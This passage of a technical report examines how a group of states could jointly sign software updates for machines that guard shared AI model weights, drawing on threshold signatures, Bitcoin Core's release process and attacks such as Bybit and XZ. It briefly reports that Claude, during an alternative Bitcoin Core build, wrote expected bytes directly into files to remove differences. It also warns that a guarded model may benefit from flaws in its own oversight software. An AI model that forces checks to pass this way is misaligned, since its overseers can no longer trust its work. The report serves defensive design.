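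Finally, the members have to coordinate more closely to make a threshold signature. They can prepare FROST's first round in advance, because it does not depend on the file. In the second round, each member's answer depends on which five members are signing, so if one drops out, the other four have to answer again. With a signature list, a state can take three weeks to review an update, sign it on a computer with no network connection, and send the signature whenever it is ready. The project behind Bitcoin Core, the main software for running the Bitcoin network, publishes separate signatures from several builders for each release.

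Porechna relates these differences to three properties: the system produces one ordinary signature, nobody can authorise alone, and the members can change the algorithm without replacing the machinery for joint approval. None of the designs in the comparison has all three, although Porechna does not claim that such a design is impossible. Threshold signatures lack the third property because their shares and signing steps depend on the mathematics of one algorithm, so a new algorithm requires new shares and signing steps. A signature list does not produce a single ordinary signature, but it lets each member change its own key separately.

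### Which algorithm is safe to rely on?

The ability to change algorithms became more important at the end of 2026. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in their *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased AI models. They named no algorithms and are withholding their methods. They see no immediate threat to the public, but both plan to move their own systems to newer standards by the middle of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended. The statement also records that eight companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, had backed the US government's call for a faster transition three days earlier.

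The newer standards come from NIST, the US standards agency, and are meant to resist quantum computers. Two of them are for signatures: ML-DSA, which relies on problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), and SLH-DSA, which relies on hash functions. Anthropic and OpenAI say NIST's new standards do not share the weaknesses.

The companies named no algorithms, so designers cannot tell whether Schnorr signatures are affected. A large quantum computer would break them anyway, because it could solve the discrete logarithm problem, and Connolly and colleagues state that FROST is not designed to resist one. An attacker who could compute secret keys from public ones could forge both signature lists and threshold signatures that used the broken algorithm. A weight-control system whose chips stay in service for years should therefore start with the newer standards.

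Lattice cryptography also came into doubt in November 2026, when Anthropic released mathematical results that included a new quantum attack on certain lattice problems. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a review by a group of cryptographers, found that the new attack needs far more computation against ML-DSA than earlier attacks, which were already impractical. Even 2^1000 quantum operations would fall far short of breaking ML-DSA's smallest version. The attack gains an advantage only as one dimension of the lattice grows, but ML-DSA keeps that dimension at 256 and gains strength in another way. Ryan's *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (2026) also concludes that the attack does not break lattice-based cryptography.

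CIRG still expects the attack to improve. It recommends using the highest security level an application can support, combining schemes based on different mathematics, and designing systems so that users can replace a scheme quickly.

A signature list suits this advice because members can change algorithms one at a time. If attackers learn to forge signatures under the old algorithm, they can approve an update by themselves while at least five of the seven members still use it. Once three members have moved to ML-DSA, the attackers can forge only four signatures, so they need at least one genuine signature. Each further move raises that number by one, until all seven members have moved and the system regains its full protection.

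### Threshold signatures with ML-DSA

ML-DSA is much harder to turn into a threshold scheme than Schnorr. Like a Schnorr signer, an ML-DSA signer computes a nonce plus a challenge times a secret, but with long lists of numbers that have to stay small. If any number in the result is too large, the signer discards the result and starts again, because publishing it would leak information about the key. For a single signer, only about 20–25% of attempts succeed.

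Shamir's method does not keep numbers small. In the earlier example, members 1 and 3 multiply member 1's share by 3/2, which is 7 modulo 11. ML-DSA works modulo 8,380,417, where 3/2 is 4,190,210. The members also have to decide together whether to discard an attempt, without revealing the values they are checking. *Thresholding Post-Quantum Signatures* (De Sclavis, Nardelli and Pedicini, 2026) surveys solutions to these problems and notes that NIST's standardisation covers only ordinary signatures. NIST is collecting proposals for threshold schemes through a separate call.

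One solution is to cut the key into small pieces that the signers only need to add together. If five of seven members must sign, this takes 35 pieces, one for each group of three members, and everyone in a group receives its piece. Any five members hold all the pieces between them, because only two members are missing and every piece has three holders. Any four members lack the piece that the other three hold. The number of pieces rises quickly with the number of members. *Efficient Threshold ML-DSA* (Celi, del Pino and colleagues, 2026) uses this method and reports results for up to six parties, with each sending at most 1 MB on average. *Mithril* (Niot, 2026), a talk by one of the scheme's designers, explains that the parties can generate the key jointly and that the team planned to submit the scheme to NIST.

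A second approach uses secure multiparty computation, in which members compute on shared secrets without revealing them. The Quorus scheme does this for any number of members but needs 16 to 29 rounds of messages and assumes most members are honest.

Kao (2026), in *FIPS 204-Compatible Threshold ML-DSA via Shamir Nonce DKG*, has the members create each nonce as its own Shamir sharing. They can then send their small answers as they are, and the combiner multiplies them by the coefficients at the end. Kao tested quorums from 2 of 3 to 32 of 45. With 3 of 5, signing took 6 to 22 milliseconds of computing, depending on the version. A trusted dealer still hands out the key shares, which is a weakness for states, and Kao leaves joint key generation to later work.

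Kao and Chang (2026) reduce the number of rounds further in *TALUS*. Their scheme does part of the checking before anyone knows which file the members will sign. It then needs only one round if it uses a trusted enclave, or two if most members are honest.

All these schemes produce standard ML-DSA signatures, which are about 3.3 KB at the middle security level. Other lattice-based threshold schemes produce signatures of 13 to 17 KB that a standard verifier rejects, so they lose the main advantage of threshold signing. The table shows how the standard-compatible schemes would fit a five-of-seven system.

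| Scheme | Rounds while signing | Who has to be trusted | Suitable for five of seven? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celi and colleagues | 3 per attempt, or 6 by Kao's count | No dealer or enclave | No, tested only up to six members |
| Quorus | 16–29 | Most members | Not if four collude |
| Kao, with an enclave | 3 | Dealer and enclave | Yes |
| Kao, fully distributed | 5 | Dealer | Yes, but see below |
| Kao, with two servers | 2 | Dealer and one of the servers | Yes |
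| TALUS, with an enclave | 1 | Enclave | Yes |
| TALUS, fully distributed | 2 | Most members | No, needs at least nine members |

The assumption that most members are honest is a serious limit here, because states choose a quorum of five so that four colluding members cannot act alone, and four is already a majority of seven. The distributed version of TALUS requires at least 2k−1 members for a quorum of k, so a quorum of five requires nine members. Part of the privacy proof for Kao's distributed version requires two honest signers in every session, so six members would have to sign to withstand four colluding members.

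The versions that use an enclave make the joint key's security depend on the kind of hardware whose record Ansari called cautionary. In TALUS, the enclave holds the nonce in readable form, and an attacker who read it could work out the key from a single signature.

These schemes are also very new. In July, Niot (2026) showed in *Key-Recovery Attacks on TALUS* that an attacker could recover the secret key from TALUS as first published. In August, Jo (2026) described an attack on a later version in *A Key-Recovery Attack on TALUS-MPC in TALUS v4*. Niot helped design the competing scheme by Celi and colleagues, but Kao and Chang have since revised TALUS and now concede that its signatures leak a little information about the key. They therefore require a new key after about 16,000 signatures. That limit would hardly affect a weight-control system, which would take about 45 years to reach it at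 one update a day. Two successful attacks within two months are more worrying, and states should wait for much longer scrutiny before they trust any design of this kind with their weights.

### Hash-based signatures

Firmware makers can also use hash-based signatures, whose security depends only on the strength of a hash function. The signer publishes the hashes of secret random numbers and later signs by revealing some of the numbers. To sign a single bit, it could publish the hashes of two numbers, then reveal the first number for a 0 or the second for a 1. Each set of numbers is safe to use only once, so schemes such as LMS and XMSS combine many sets under one public key, and the signer must keep a record of which sets it has used. SLH-DSA doesn't need this record, but its signatures are larger.

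Hash-based signature schemes are hard to split among members because hashing does not preserve sums. In Schnorr signing, members can work on their shares separately and add the results. But if two members each hash their share of a secret, the results do not add up to the hash of the secret. The members would have to compute each hash jointly, using secure multiparty computation, and a signature requires a great many hashes.

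De Sclavis and colleagues describe a way around this for LMS and XMSS. A trusted dealer prepares all the one-time secrets in advance, splits them among the members, and publishes a large table of values that the signers need to put them back together. Each possible group of signers gets its own range of one-time keys, so no two groups use the same key. If five of seven members must sign, there are 21 possible groups, and a key that can make about a million signatures would leave each group roughly 50,000. That is enough for updates, but the need for a dealer makes the method unsuitable for rival states. The method is also impractical for SLH-DSA because the table would be far too large.

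Porechna found no complete threshold version of SLH-DSA that works without a dealer. An early proposal called PRAWNS may lead to one, but its designers have not yet solved joint key generation. Its security condition would also allow at most two dishonest members when five of seven members must sign. A signature list doesn't need a threshold scheme, because each member signs as usual with its own hash-based key.

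### A choice for a small group of states

A list of separate signatures is the better choice for a small group of states that want to hold each other accountable. It identifies the members who approved an update, requires no joint key ceremony, and works with standard algorithms today. A joint signature has the advantage of working with existing verifiers, but members gain little from this because they control the software that checks the signatures.

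Members could also follow CIRG's advice on combining different mathematics. Each member would sign every update with both ML-DSA and SLH-DSA, and the verifier would count a member's approval only if both signatures were valid. An attacker would then have to break both lattice-based and hash-based cryptography. At the highest security level, an ML-DSA signature takes about 4.6 KB and a compact SLH-DSA signature about 30 KB, so five members' pairs would add about 172 KB to an update. A server can easily handle that, although a very small security chip might have difficulty.

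Threshold signatures remain useful where the hardware accepts only one key, or where its keys are permanent, as in Petrie's off-switch design. If the permanent key were a jointly generated threshold key, the members could give a newcomer a share without changing the chips. But they would lose the record of who had signed, and could never be sure that former members had destroyed their old shares. FROST is the most thoroughly specified scheme for this purpose, but a quantum computer could break its keys, so it is poorly suited to long-lived hardware whose key can't be replaced. Until a threshold version of ML-DSA has withstood several years of attack, it would be safer to keep single-key hardware out of the parts of the system that can release the weights.

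## What do Bitcoin Core's multi-builder release signatures prove?

Bitcoin Core has published a list of separate signatures with each release since version 22.0 in 2021, so it shows how such a list works in practice. A tampered copy of the program could steal its users' money, so several people compile each release independently and sign the hashes of the resulting files. Each signed statement is a build attestation, which is different from remote attestation.

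### From one key to many

Before version 22.0, users relied on a release key that belonged to one person, the lead maintainer, known as laanwj. In *Threshold signing for releases* (January 2021), laanwj asked for a way to share the signing among several people, such as an M-of-N scheme. Ideally, users could still check the result with GnuPG (GPG), the free signing program they already used, because few would adopt a special tool.

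Another developer, MarcoFalke, replied that separate signatures would be easier to collect, but that each user would then have to decide whose signatures to check and how many to require. laanwj agreed and added that a signed file could carry several signatures but no rule about them.

The project chose the list anyway. In August, dongcarl (2021, *release*) put the hashes in one file and everyone's signatures in another. The old format combined the text and its signature in a single file, which forced all signers to use the same algorithm. In the developers' chat channel, #bitcoin-core-dev (2021), laanwj explained that the new signatures can be joined end to end. Each one also covers the whole file, leaving no unsigned area where somebody could insert text.

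The change surprised some users. One who had followed the download page's instructions and looked for the old key's signature filed a complaint titled *SHA256SUMS not signed by laanwj*. In April 2022, laanwj closed the request for threshold signing because build attestations had made it unnecessary, though users still had to decide for themselves how many signatures to require.

### From source code to published release

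Version 31.0 is a recent example. Chow (2026), in *Bitcoin Core v31.0 Released*, announced it on 21 April, and fanquake (2026), in *Bitcoin Core v31.1 Released*, announced a successor in July. Bitcoin Core's *Release Process* sets out these steps:

1. A maintainer attaches a signed tag to the source code, which fixes the exact version that everyone will build.
2. Builders compile it with Guix, a tool that gives each of them the same compiler and libraries. Each builder signs a file of the resulting hashes and submits it to a public repository.
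3. Once three builders' results match for Windows and macOS, a keyholder for each system signs the programs with a key that the system recognises. The keyholders publish these signatures separately from the programs.
4. Builders attach the keyholders' signatures to their own copies, hash the results and sign a second file of hashes.
5. After six or more builders' results match, a maintainer joins their signatures from step 4 into one file and uploads it with the programs.

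The number in step 5 was three until glozow raised it in an edit to the release document. A release can have many more signatures than that. Version 23.0, for example, had at least 17 valid ones.

Step 4 also lets the builders check the keyholders. A keyholder supplies only a signature, which the builders attach to programs they compiled themselves. If the keyholder had also altered the program, the published file would not match the builders' hashes.

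Taking part requires few resources. In *Bitcoin Core Guix Attestation Guide*, Kaburu describes attesting version 31.0 as a volunteer. The build takes four to eight hours on an eight-core computer with at least 8 GB of memory. An automated check then compares the volunteer's hashes with everyone else's and flags any mismatch. The published signature file contains only signatures from step 4, so it omits builders who stop after step 2, as Kaburu says most volunteers do.

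The early steps can go quickly. Builders use a fixed reference time instead of the current time so that their files match. In the Windows signing log posted by hebasto (2026), in *release*, that time is the evening of 15 April, and the Windows keyholder signed about six hours later. One build takes roughly that long, so any careful review of the source has to happen before step 1.

### Who counts the signatures?

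Bitcoin Core leaves users to check and count the signatures themselves. Its *Download* page calls verification "optional but highly recommended" and suggests that users choose a few builders they trust. The user imports those builders' public keys into GPG, checks their signatures on the file of hashes, and compares the downloaded program's hash with the one in the file.

The verify.py script automates most of the verification. It downloads the hashes and signatures, uses GPG to check the signatures, and compares the hashes with the release files. Bitcoin Core's *Verify Binaries* guide describes two options that together look like a k-of-n rule. The `--trusted-keys` option names the signers the user trusts, and `--min-good-sigs` sets the number of signatures required.

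However, the script counts every valid signature towards the minimum, including those from keys that the user has not marked as trusted. In a test that a reviewer posted in the discussion of *contrib* (theuni, 2023), the script found 17 valid signatures on version 23.0, none from a trusted key. Two came from expired keys and one from a revoked key, but the script still reported all 13 files as verified.

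The documentation makes this easy to misread. A draft called the second option `--min-trusted-sigs`. A reviewer corrected the name, but the guide still says the example requires "at least 10 trusted signatures". In March 2026, dplusplus1024 (2026) proposed in *verifybinaries* to count only trusted signatures, then withdrew the change after concluding that the existing behaviour was probably intentional. A maintainer replied that this was at least the second such confusion in two months and that the project should make the script clearer.

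The script can count a signature only if the user has the signer's public key, because GPG cannot check it otherwise. But the download page gives a command that imports every builder's key at once, and anyone can ask to add a key to that collection. Kaburu's guide tells new builders to submit their key with their first attestation. One person who got several keys accepted under different names could therefore supply several of the signatures that the script counts.

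The FlexHEG counting program avoids this problem because it ignores signers not in its table. It has no separate test for expired or revoked keys, though, so members would have to remove a stolen key from the table on every machine. Accepting an old signature from a key that has since expired may be harmless, but a revoked key is riskier because a thief may have made and backdated the signature.

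Small details of a verification script can also change its result. A commenter in *Stop the GPG verification madness* (2022) found that searching GPG's output for "Good signature" fails on a computer set to a language other than English. The script now reads GPG's machine-readable codes instead, and a system shared by several states would need to do the same.

### What matching hashes establish

A build attestation is a signed statement that a particular person compiled a particular version of the source and obtained files with the listed hashes. If six independent builders report the same hashes, the published program almost certainly comes from the published source. An attacker who replaced the program on the website, or who infected one builder's computer, would cause a mismatch. The attacker would have to corrupt all six builders in the same way to go unnoticed, so the check works as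 long as one builder is honest and has a clean computer.

That reasoning fails if the builders share a weakness. Bitcoin Magazine's *The Core Issue* traces the project's caution to a 1984 essay by computer scientist Ken Thompson, who warned that a compromised compiler can produce a harmful program from harmless source code. Guix gives every builder the same compiler, so if that compiler inserted a back door, all six builders would produce the same harmful program with matching hashes.

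One remedy is to build the program with separately constructed tools as well. In May 2026, 0xB10C built the main Linux program of version 31.0 with Nix, a system similar to Guix but with its own chain of tools (*Matching Hashes*, 2026). The hash was identical to the official one, so a back door from the Guix compiler would have had to appear in the Nix build too.

This is encouraging but incomplete evidence. 0xB10C had the AI system Claude do most of the work, gave it files from a Guix build, and did not review its roughly 80 changes. Claude got around some differences by writing the expected bytes directly into the files. Both toolchains use the GCC compiler. The result doesn't cover the other programs in the release or the Windows and macOS versions.

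### What the signatures leave open

The builders certify that a release matches its source, not that the source is good. Bitcoin Core's developers fixed a vulnerability of medium or high severity in version 29.0 and announced in the notes for version 31.0 that they would disclose it. Builders had signed earlier releases that contained the flaw, and their attestations were still correct because those programs matched their source. Finding such flaws depends on code review and testing.

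Neither the signatures nor the software enforces the six-builder rule, which is written in a document for maintainers. Whoever controls the website could publish a program with two signatures, or none, and a user who skipped the optional check could install it.

Windows and macOS themselves check the signatures from step 3, each of which still comes from a single keyholder. hebasto's log shows one certificate, in the name of Bitcoin Core Code Signing LLC. gruve-p (2022), in *doc*, suggested a different keyholder for each release, but a maintainer said the project would not change keyholders for every release candidate. Someone who stole the Windows key could sign a fake version that Windows would attribute to the project. Only users who checked the builders' signatures or compiled the program themselves would notice.

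Bitcoin Core also never updates itself. According to Bitcoin Magazine, Bitcoin Core's developers reject automatic updates because such updates would let a single group send harmful code to every computer on the network. Users have to download and install each new version themselves, so anyone who distrusts a release can keep running the old one.

### CHAINIAC: making the machine enforce the rule

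Nikitin, Kokoris-Kogias and colleagues (2017) designed and tested *CHAINIAC*, an update system in which the user's computer rejects any release that has not passed a similar process. They built only a prototype, but it fills several of the gaps in Bitcoin Core's procedure.

Developers first check the source of a release, and a set number of them must sign a hash that covers both the source and the compiled programs. A policy file lists the required number and the developers' public keys. The release then goes to a group of servers called witnesses, which check the developers' signatures against the policy. Some witnesses, called build verifiers, also compile the source and compare the result with the developers' compiled programs. If enough witnesses approve, they produce a collective signature and add the release to a public log. The user's computer accepts only releases with that signature.

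To tolerate f dishonest or broken witnesses, CHAINIAC needs at least 3f + 1 witnesses in total and signatures from at least 2f + 1 of them. For f = 2, this means seven witnesses and five signatures, as in the seven-member example.

The formula prevents two conflicting releases from both being approved. As with the seven members, any two groups of five share at least three witnesses, and at most two of these are dishonest. At least one honest witness would therefore have to sign both releases, which honest witnesses refuse to do. If only four signatures were required, two groups might share just one witness, who could be dishonest and sign both releases. In general, two groups share at least 2(2f + 1) − (3f + 1) = f + 1 witnesses, one more than the number that may be dishonest.

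The log makes secret updates difficult. A government might force enough developers to sign a special version for a few users. In CHAINIAC, those users' computers would reject it unless the witnesses had also approved it and logged it where everyone could see it. Each release contains the hash of the one before, so nobody can quietly remove an entry. In a weight-control system, the same rule would stop five members from sending an update to one data centre without the other two members finding out.

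Witnesses also sign the current time and the hash of the latest release at least once an hour. A computer with a roughly accurate clock can detect when these messages stop arriving, which may mean that someone is hiding a newer release from it. The log includes signed links that skip over many releases, so a computer that has been off for a year can verify the newest version without checking each one in between.

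The collective signature is a compromise between the two methods of joint signing. It is nearly as small as a single signature but records which witnesses were missing, so it keeps the accountability that a threshold signature loses. However, it uses Schnorr signatures, which a large quantum computer could break.

Its use in CHAINIAC has another drawback for states. The user's computer checks only the witnesses' signature and relies on them to have counted the developers' signatures correctly. Five dishonest witnesses out of seven could approve a release that no developer had signed. In a weight-control system, the machine should check the members' own signatures, even if witnesses check them too.

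### What the checks cost

Compiling the software takes most of the processor time. Nikitin and colleagues tested CHAINIAC on packages from Debian, a widely used version of Linux, and ran simulated groups of up to 127 witnesses. Each witness spent between 5 and 30 minutes of processor time per package. They estimated that a server costing $10 a month could rebuild all of Debian's security updates, about eight packages a day. A witness needed about 20 seconds of processor time to produce a signed snapshot of an entire 52,000-package repository. The check added 16% to the data users downloaded when looking for updates.

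For these figures, the researchers measured build times on only four machines and applied those times to the larger groups. They describe the prototype as not yet of production quality.

They also found that honest builds can produce different hashes. Of the 127 packages they rebuilt, 20 gave a different hash from the one Debian had published, including 10 of the 50 packages they had picked at random from a set that Debian listed as reproducible. States would need to investigate a mismatch before treating it as sabotage, and to make the enforcement software build reproducibly before requiring matching hashes for updates.

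### What a weight-control system could copy

Members could adopt much of Bitcoin Core's process, but they would have to change who signs, what a signature means and who enforces the required number of signatures.

| Part of the process | What members could copy | What they would have to change |
|---|---|---|
| Building | Independent builds from one tagged version of the source | Every member builds for itself, and some use a separate toolchain |
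| Signing | Separate signatures, each covering the whole file | A fixed list of members with one vote each, instead of volunteers |
| Counting | A published minimum | The machine enforces the minimum and ignores unlisted or revoked keys |
| Publishing | CHAINIAC's public log and regular time messages | A machine that stops receiving the messages stops releasing the weights |
| Platform signatures | Adding them after the builds match | No single keyholder can get new code accepted |

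If a volunteer can compile Bitcoin Core on a home computer in a day, a member government can compile the enforcement software, which should be much smaller. A member that compiles the software itself does not need to trust the other members' attestations. The attestations still help find errors, because a member whose hash differs from the other six knows that something is wrong, possibly on its own computers.

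Secrecy need not prevent independent builds either. Nikitin and colleagues point out that a company could show its source code only to build verifiers who had signed confidentiality agreements. Members could likewise keep the enforcement software secret from the public, as long as every member received the full source code.

Members would also need to distinguish confirming that a program matches its source from approving its installation. A Bitcoin Core builder's signature only confirms the match. A government might likewise confirm the hash of an update it opposed, to help other members compare results. If the machines counted that signature as consent, they would record a vote the government did not intend to cast. Approval should therefore be a separate signed message containing the program's hash, its version number and the decision to install it, and the machines should count only these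 messages.

Bitcoin Core's order of steps is useful where the hardware requires a manufacturer's or contractor's signature. Members could first build and compare the unsigned program, then have the company sign it and attach that signature to their own copies. This would show that the company had added only a signature. Members would still need their own check, because if the company's signature were sufficient by itself, the company could later sign a different program.

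The biggest difference from Bitcoin is that a member of a weight-control system cannot protect itself by refusing an update. A Bitcoin user who distrusts a release can ignore it and keep their own money safe. In a weight-control system, the other members' machines hold the same weights and could leak them after a bad update. A member who distrusts an update must therefore stop it everywhere, which it can do only with enough allies to form a blocking group. Its decision to sign matters much more than a Bitcoin builder's, so a matching hash is not enough reason to sign.

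## What should a member check before it signs?

A machine that counts signatures can confirm that five members approved an update, but not that any of them examined it. Attackers have exploited this, either by changing what signers saw or by corrupting the source release that everyone else relied on.

### Three valid signatures at Bybit

On 21 February 2025, thieves emptied a wallet belonging to Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange in Dubai. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea and put the loss at about $1.5 billion (*North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack*, 2025).

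The Bybit wallet needed three authorised signatures to pay out. Rivas, Santos and Sanz explain in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (2025) that the wallet was two programs on the Ethereum blockchain. The first held the funds and the address of the second. The second contained the rules, including the number of signatures required. Anyone who could change the stored address could replace the rules, so that address was the wallet's update channel.

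Bybit's signers approved transactions through a website run by Safe, the wallet's supplier. The attackers broke into a Safe developer's computer and altered a script on the site. They altered it on 19 February, according to a forensic report quoted by The Daily Hodl (2025), and waited for Bybit's next transaction. The script worked normally for everyone except Bybit's signers. When they opened what looked like a routine transfer between Bybit's own wallets, the website displayed that transfer but sent different data for signing. Their three signatures let the wallet run the attackers' code, which changed the stored address and so updated the wallet's software.

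Bybit's signers could have noticed that the request was false, because the altered website did not control the separate devices that held their keys. But at best, those devices showed the request as fields of code. The attackers had given their function the ordinary name "transfer", and the clearest sign of the attack was one field that had changed from 0 to 1. Even that was not unusual, since Bybit had signed a legitimate request of the same type in January. CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis* reports that Ben Zhou, Bybit's chief executive and the last to sign, said he had not checked the data on his device.

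The quorum of three added little protection because all three signers relied on the same website. The attackers stole no keys and broke no cryptography. Two security firms found no intrusion in Bybit's own systems, according to Bybit (2025). Four months earlier, thieves had used a similar method to take about $50 million from another company, Radiant Capital.

Syed, Khan and Akrama (2026), in *Intent-Bound Authorization for Cryptocurrency Withdrawals Under Backend Compromise*, discuss a larger and more recent case, in which the exchange Binance lost an estimated $6.3 billion in October 2026. Binance's preliminary account also mentions no evidence of leaked wallet keys. Syed, Khan and Akrama warn that a quorum can approve a malicious request if every participant trusts the same compromised approval service.

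### XZ Utils: when the release itself is bad

XZ Utils is compression software found on most Linux systems. A single volunteer had maintained it since 2009. In *Wolves in the Repository*, Przymus and Durieux (2025) trace how a newcomer gradually took over much of the work. The newcomer first appeared in October 2021, could change the project's repository (its shared store of source code) from 2022, and did most of the maintenance in 2023. Early in 2024, the newcomer published two versions containing a back door that let anyone with a particular secret key get into affected servers.

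Most of the back door was in the public repository, disguised as compressed files for testing. The script that extracted it and inserted it into the program was only in the release package, the bundle of source files that people download and compile. Such packages often differ slightly from the repository, so the difference did not look suspicious. Freund (2024) announced the discovery in March, in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, after investigating why logins had become slow, with a failed login taking 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. Few systems had installed the bad versions by then.

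Independent builds alone would not have revealed this attack. If six people had compiled the release package in the same way, they could all have obtained the same hash, and their build attestations would have been correct. They would have seen a difference only if they had also compiled the repository's version, which lacked the script. Members should therefore build from the repository they have reviewed, as Bitcoin Core's builders do.

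Attackers can also put the whole back door in the repository. *Not In My Git Yard* (2026) describes how intruders did this to PHP, a widely used programming language, in 2021. Every build from that source would have contained the back door, but the project detected the change before an official release.

The XZ case also shows why members have to review the libraries loaded with the enforcement software, as well as its main program. The attackers targeted OpenSSH, which handles remote logins and does not use XZ directly. Some versions of Linux loaded XZ alongside OpenSSH through another library, and the back door then replaced the function that checks signatures. A back door in a minor library could also replace the function that checks members' approvals.

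### A checklist for signers

Lit Protocol publishes the checks its signers make before they approve a new version. The signers confirm that GitHub's automated build service made the program from reviewed source code, recompute the hash in the proposal, and review the changes since the currently approved release.

This is a good start, but states would need more. The signers recompute a hash from a settings file that names a particular program. This calculation does not show that the program matches its source, so the signers depend on GitHub's record for that. They then approve the update through Safe's web interface, the same kind of interface that attackers used to deceive Bybit's signers. Safe has since made its server reject a signature that does not match the proposed transaction, but an altered web page could still mislead a signer.

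A member of a weight-control system could follow a stricter procedure:

1. Get the complete source from the repository and compare it with the source of the version now running. Read every change, including changes to libraries, settings, build scripts and test files.
2. Compile that source on the member's own computers and record the program's hash.
3. Write an approval message containing the hash, the version number, the system it applies to and an expiry date.
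4. Move the program and the message to an offline signing device with its own screen. The device recomputes the hash and displays the message.
5. Compare the display with the record from step 2, and sign only if they agree.

In step 1, members have to compare the proposed version with the one now running. Suppose version 20 is running and the members reject version 21. If they then compare version 22 only with version 21, they could miss a harmful change that both contain.

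The XZ attackers hid malicious code in compressed test data because such files are hard to read. *Build Code is Still Code* (2026) presents a tool called Foreman that limits which files each stage of a build may open. Compiling a program should not normally require its test files, so the researchers prohibited XZ's build from opening them at that stage, and Foreman flagged the two files that held the malicious code. The researchers knew where the back door was when they wrote the rule, so this result does not show how many unknown attacks Foreman would catch. Still, the rule is sensible for almost any program, and members could refuse an update containing a file that nobody can explain.

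In the CCF framework, a member can make its vote depend on the exact content of a proposal. Microsoft supplies a template that turns an expected proposal into a ballot script. The script votes yes only if the submitted proposal has exactly one action, with the expected name and values, so if somebody substitutes a different measurement, the vote becomes a no. The member has to create the script from the hash it computed itself. If it used the proposal it had downloaded, the script would only confirm that the proposal matched itself. CCF also lets a proposer tie a proposal to one service, so nobody can reuse it on another.

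A member that uses a ballot script still needs a trustworthy display, because malware could replace the script with one that always votes yes. *Towards Secure Decentralized Applications and Consensus Protocols in Blockchains* (2025) likewise explains that if a wallet's signing device has no screen, an attacker who controls the computer can show the correct details while the device signs something else.

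The display also has to be understandable. *What I Sign Is Not What I See* (2026) observes that designers built wallet signatures for computers to verify, not for people to interpret. Rivas and colleagues think a simpler wallet that couldn't run arbitrary code could have shown Bybit's signers a readable request. A weight-control system has only a few kinds of decision, so its devices could display "Install version 21 of the enforcement software", followed by the hash.

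Consent to use the weights and approval of new software should be different kinds of message, and machines should never accept one in place of the other. Syed and colleagues propose a similar separation for exchanges, where the credentials for ordinary withdrawals could not authorise a change to the wallet's code. That rule would have blocked the request that Bybit's signers approved.

The expiry date in step 3 limits how long an attacker can hold an approval before using it. In April 2026, attackers took about $285 million from Drift, a trading and lending service on the Solana blockchain. BlockSec's *Drift Protocol Incident* (2026), written before Drift had published a full account, concludes that they misled two of five authorised signers, which was enough to approve a transfer of control. Solana transactions normally expire within minutes, but these used a feature that keeps them valid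 indefinitely. Drift happened to change its group of signers on 27 March, which cancelled the signatures the attackers had collected. They obtained new ones by 30 March and used them on 1 April. Governments need more than minutes to review an update, but an approval could expire after, say, two months, or as soon as the list of members changes.

### When seven reviews amount to one

These checks protect the system only if members carry them out separately. Suppose that any single review has a one in ten chance of missing a particular back door, and that five of seven members must approve an update. If the seven reviews are independent, the chance that at least five miss it is

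21 × 0.1⁵ × 0.9² + 7 × 0.1⁶ × 0.9 + 0.1⁷ ≈ 0.00018,

or about one in 5,700. If all seven members rely on one contractor's report, the chance is one in ten.

The chance that a back door gets through is still one in ten if five members share the report and the other two do their own reviews, because the five are a quorum and the other two are one short of a blocking group. However, a member that finds a back door can show the others the relevant lines of code. If one convincing discovery is enough to stop the update, the back door gets through only if every separate review misses it.

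| Reviews | Chance of approval if members only vote | Chance if one discovery stops the update |
|---|---|---|
| Seven separate reviews | 1 in 5,700 | 1 in 10 million |
| Five members share a review, two do their own | 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 |
| All seven share one review | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |

Members should therefore exchange findings before they sign, even if they disagree about much else. The figures for separate reviews are optimistic, because a back door that is hard for one expert to spot is usually hard for others too. Reviewers are also more likely to make the same mistakes if they use the same search tools or have had the same training.

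A shared source of information has the same effect as a shared reviewer. Syed and colleagues tested a program that compares payments with a signed record of what the customer wanted. It rejected 1,200 bad requests, but when they compromised the source of those records, malicious requests passed. Seven governments that download the source code from one server have a similar problem, unless they compare the hashes of their copies through another channel.

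### AI as author and reviewer

AI models can read far more code than a human team can, and they can find back doors in compiled programs. *Binary Diff Summarization using Large Language Models* (2025) tested two OpenAI models, GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5 mini, on XZ. Each model summarised the differences between a clean version of the compiled library and the compromised one, and then judged both sets of summaries. GPT-5 identified the change as malicious from either set. GPT-5 mini identified it as malicious from GPT-5's summaries but judged it harmless from its own.

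GPT-5 recognised the attack from GPT-5 mini's summaries, so they evidently contained enough information to reveal it. A member that looked only at GPT-5 mini's verdict would have approved the update. One famous attack, which may have been in the models' training data, can't establish an error rate for new back doors, and newer models now outperform both. But the result suggests that members should exchange the details of AI reviews as well as the verdicts, and have different models examine those details.

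If every member reviewed updates with the same AI model, the risk would be higher than the one-in-ten example implies. An attacker with access to that model could test a back door on it privately and keep rewriting the code until the model approved it. By the time the update reached the members, the model might be almost certain to miss the back door. The same is true of any review tool the attacker can obtain. Members could reduce the risk by using models from different developers and keeping some of their review methods secret. They should also avoid relying on the jointly held model to review the software that guards it, because that model may have the most to gain from a flaw.

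An AI system can also miss an attack on a component it does not check. Bybit already had one that checked for suspicious withdrawals. Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* reports that the system did not stop the theft and that examining Safe's website was probably outside its scope.

AI-written code needs the same checks as any other code, but there may be much more of it. Unreviewed AI changes, like those in 0xB10C's alternative build of Bitcoin Core, are acceptable in an experiment but not in software that protects jointly held weights. If AI can produce changes faster than seven governments can read them, members can limit the size of each update or demand evidence that takes less time to check than the code.

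### Requiring a proof with each update

A machine-checked proof can provide that evidence. The programmer states mathematically what the software must do and writes a proof in a language such as Lean. A small program called the kernel then checks every step. Unlike tests, which cover only the inputs somebody tries, a proof covers every input the statement allows.

For a weight-control system, the main statement could be:

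*For every request r and every state of the system, if the software releases the key for r, then at least k different members on the current list have validly signed r.*

A second statement would be that only an approved update can change k or the list. Each new version would come with proofs of both statements, and every member would run the checker on its own computers before signing. If a rival state or an AI had changed the 5 to a 1, or made the code count one signature five times, there would be no valid proof of both. Members could reject the update without finding the harmful line.

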